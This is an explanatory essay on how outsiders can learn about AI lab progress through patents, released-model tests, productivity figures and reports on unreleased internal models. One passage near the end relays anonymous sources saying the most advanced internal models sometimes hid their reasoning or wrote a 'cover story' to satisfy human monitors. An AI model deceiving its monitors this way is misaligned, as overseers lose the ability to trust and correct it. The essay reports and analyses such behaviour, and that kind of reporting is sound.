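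Patents contain much more detail, but they are published late. The US normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date, three times the length of DeepMind's reported embargo. An applicant who files only in the US can ask to keep the application private until the patent is granted. Labs also have good reasons not to patent training methods. A patent with inventors from two competing labs would be strong evidence of joint work, but the absence of such patents would be very weak evidence against it.

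Of these traces, tests of released models are the best evidence of what models can do, because anyone can repeat them, but they are poor evidence of knowledge spreading between labs. If OpenAI releases a model with a new ability and Google matches it four months later, Google may have worked out the method from the product, hired someone who knew it, or been developing the ability all along, and the test scores would be the same in each case.

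Outsiders can make bolder estimates from figures that companies publish about their own work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done (Kwa, 2026). Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

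A simple formula (not Kwa's own) illustrates how sensitive such estimates are. Let a researcher's output grow by

$$U=c^{\,s}$$

where $c$ is the growth in code and $s$ is the importance of code to research, between 0 and 1. With $c=8$ and $s=0.5$, output grows by a factor of 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, $c$ falls to 4 and the factor to 2. If code also matters less, with $s=0.3$, the factor is only 1.5. Outsiders know the 8 but have to guess the rest.

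### Models that labs keep to themselves

Most of these sources become useful when a company releases a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources described a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

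That is a large number of sources, and neither company denied in its reply that the models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. It is less clear what "far more powerful" means, because Mills's sources gave no test scores. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described its most capable internal model as only slightly better overall than Mythos 5. The gap could have grown a lot by November, or employees may judge capability differently from the company's report.

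A model that stays inside the company may have no system card, no release report under SB 53 and no product for outsiders to test. California still receives summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. An embedded evaluator has the best chance of learning about such a model, but Lorica notes that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models during its eleven weeks there.

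Even an evaluator with full access could be misled about why a model did something. METR reads models' reasoning as part of its work, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

The public has mostly learned about internal models from what they do. Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude, and to the Hugging Face break-in. Labs choose when to announce a proof, and an attack on another company is hard to hide. But if a lab quietly used a model to make its next one cheaper to train, outsiders would see neither an announcement nor an attack.

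Some people at the companies would like to keep the strongest models internal and sell their abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could then receive many more research papers written by AI but learn less and less about the models that wrote them.
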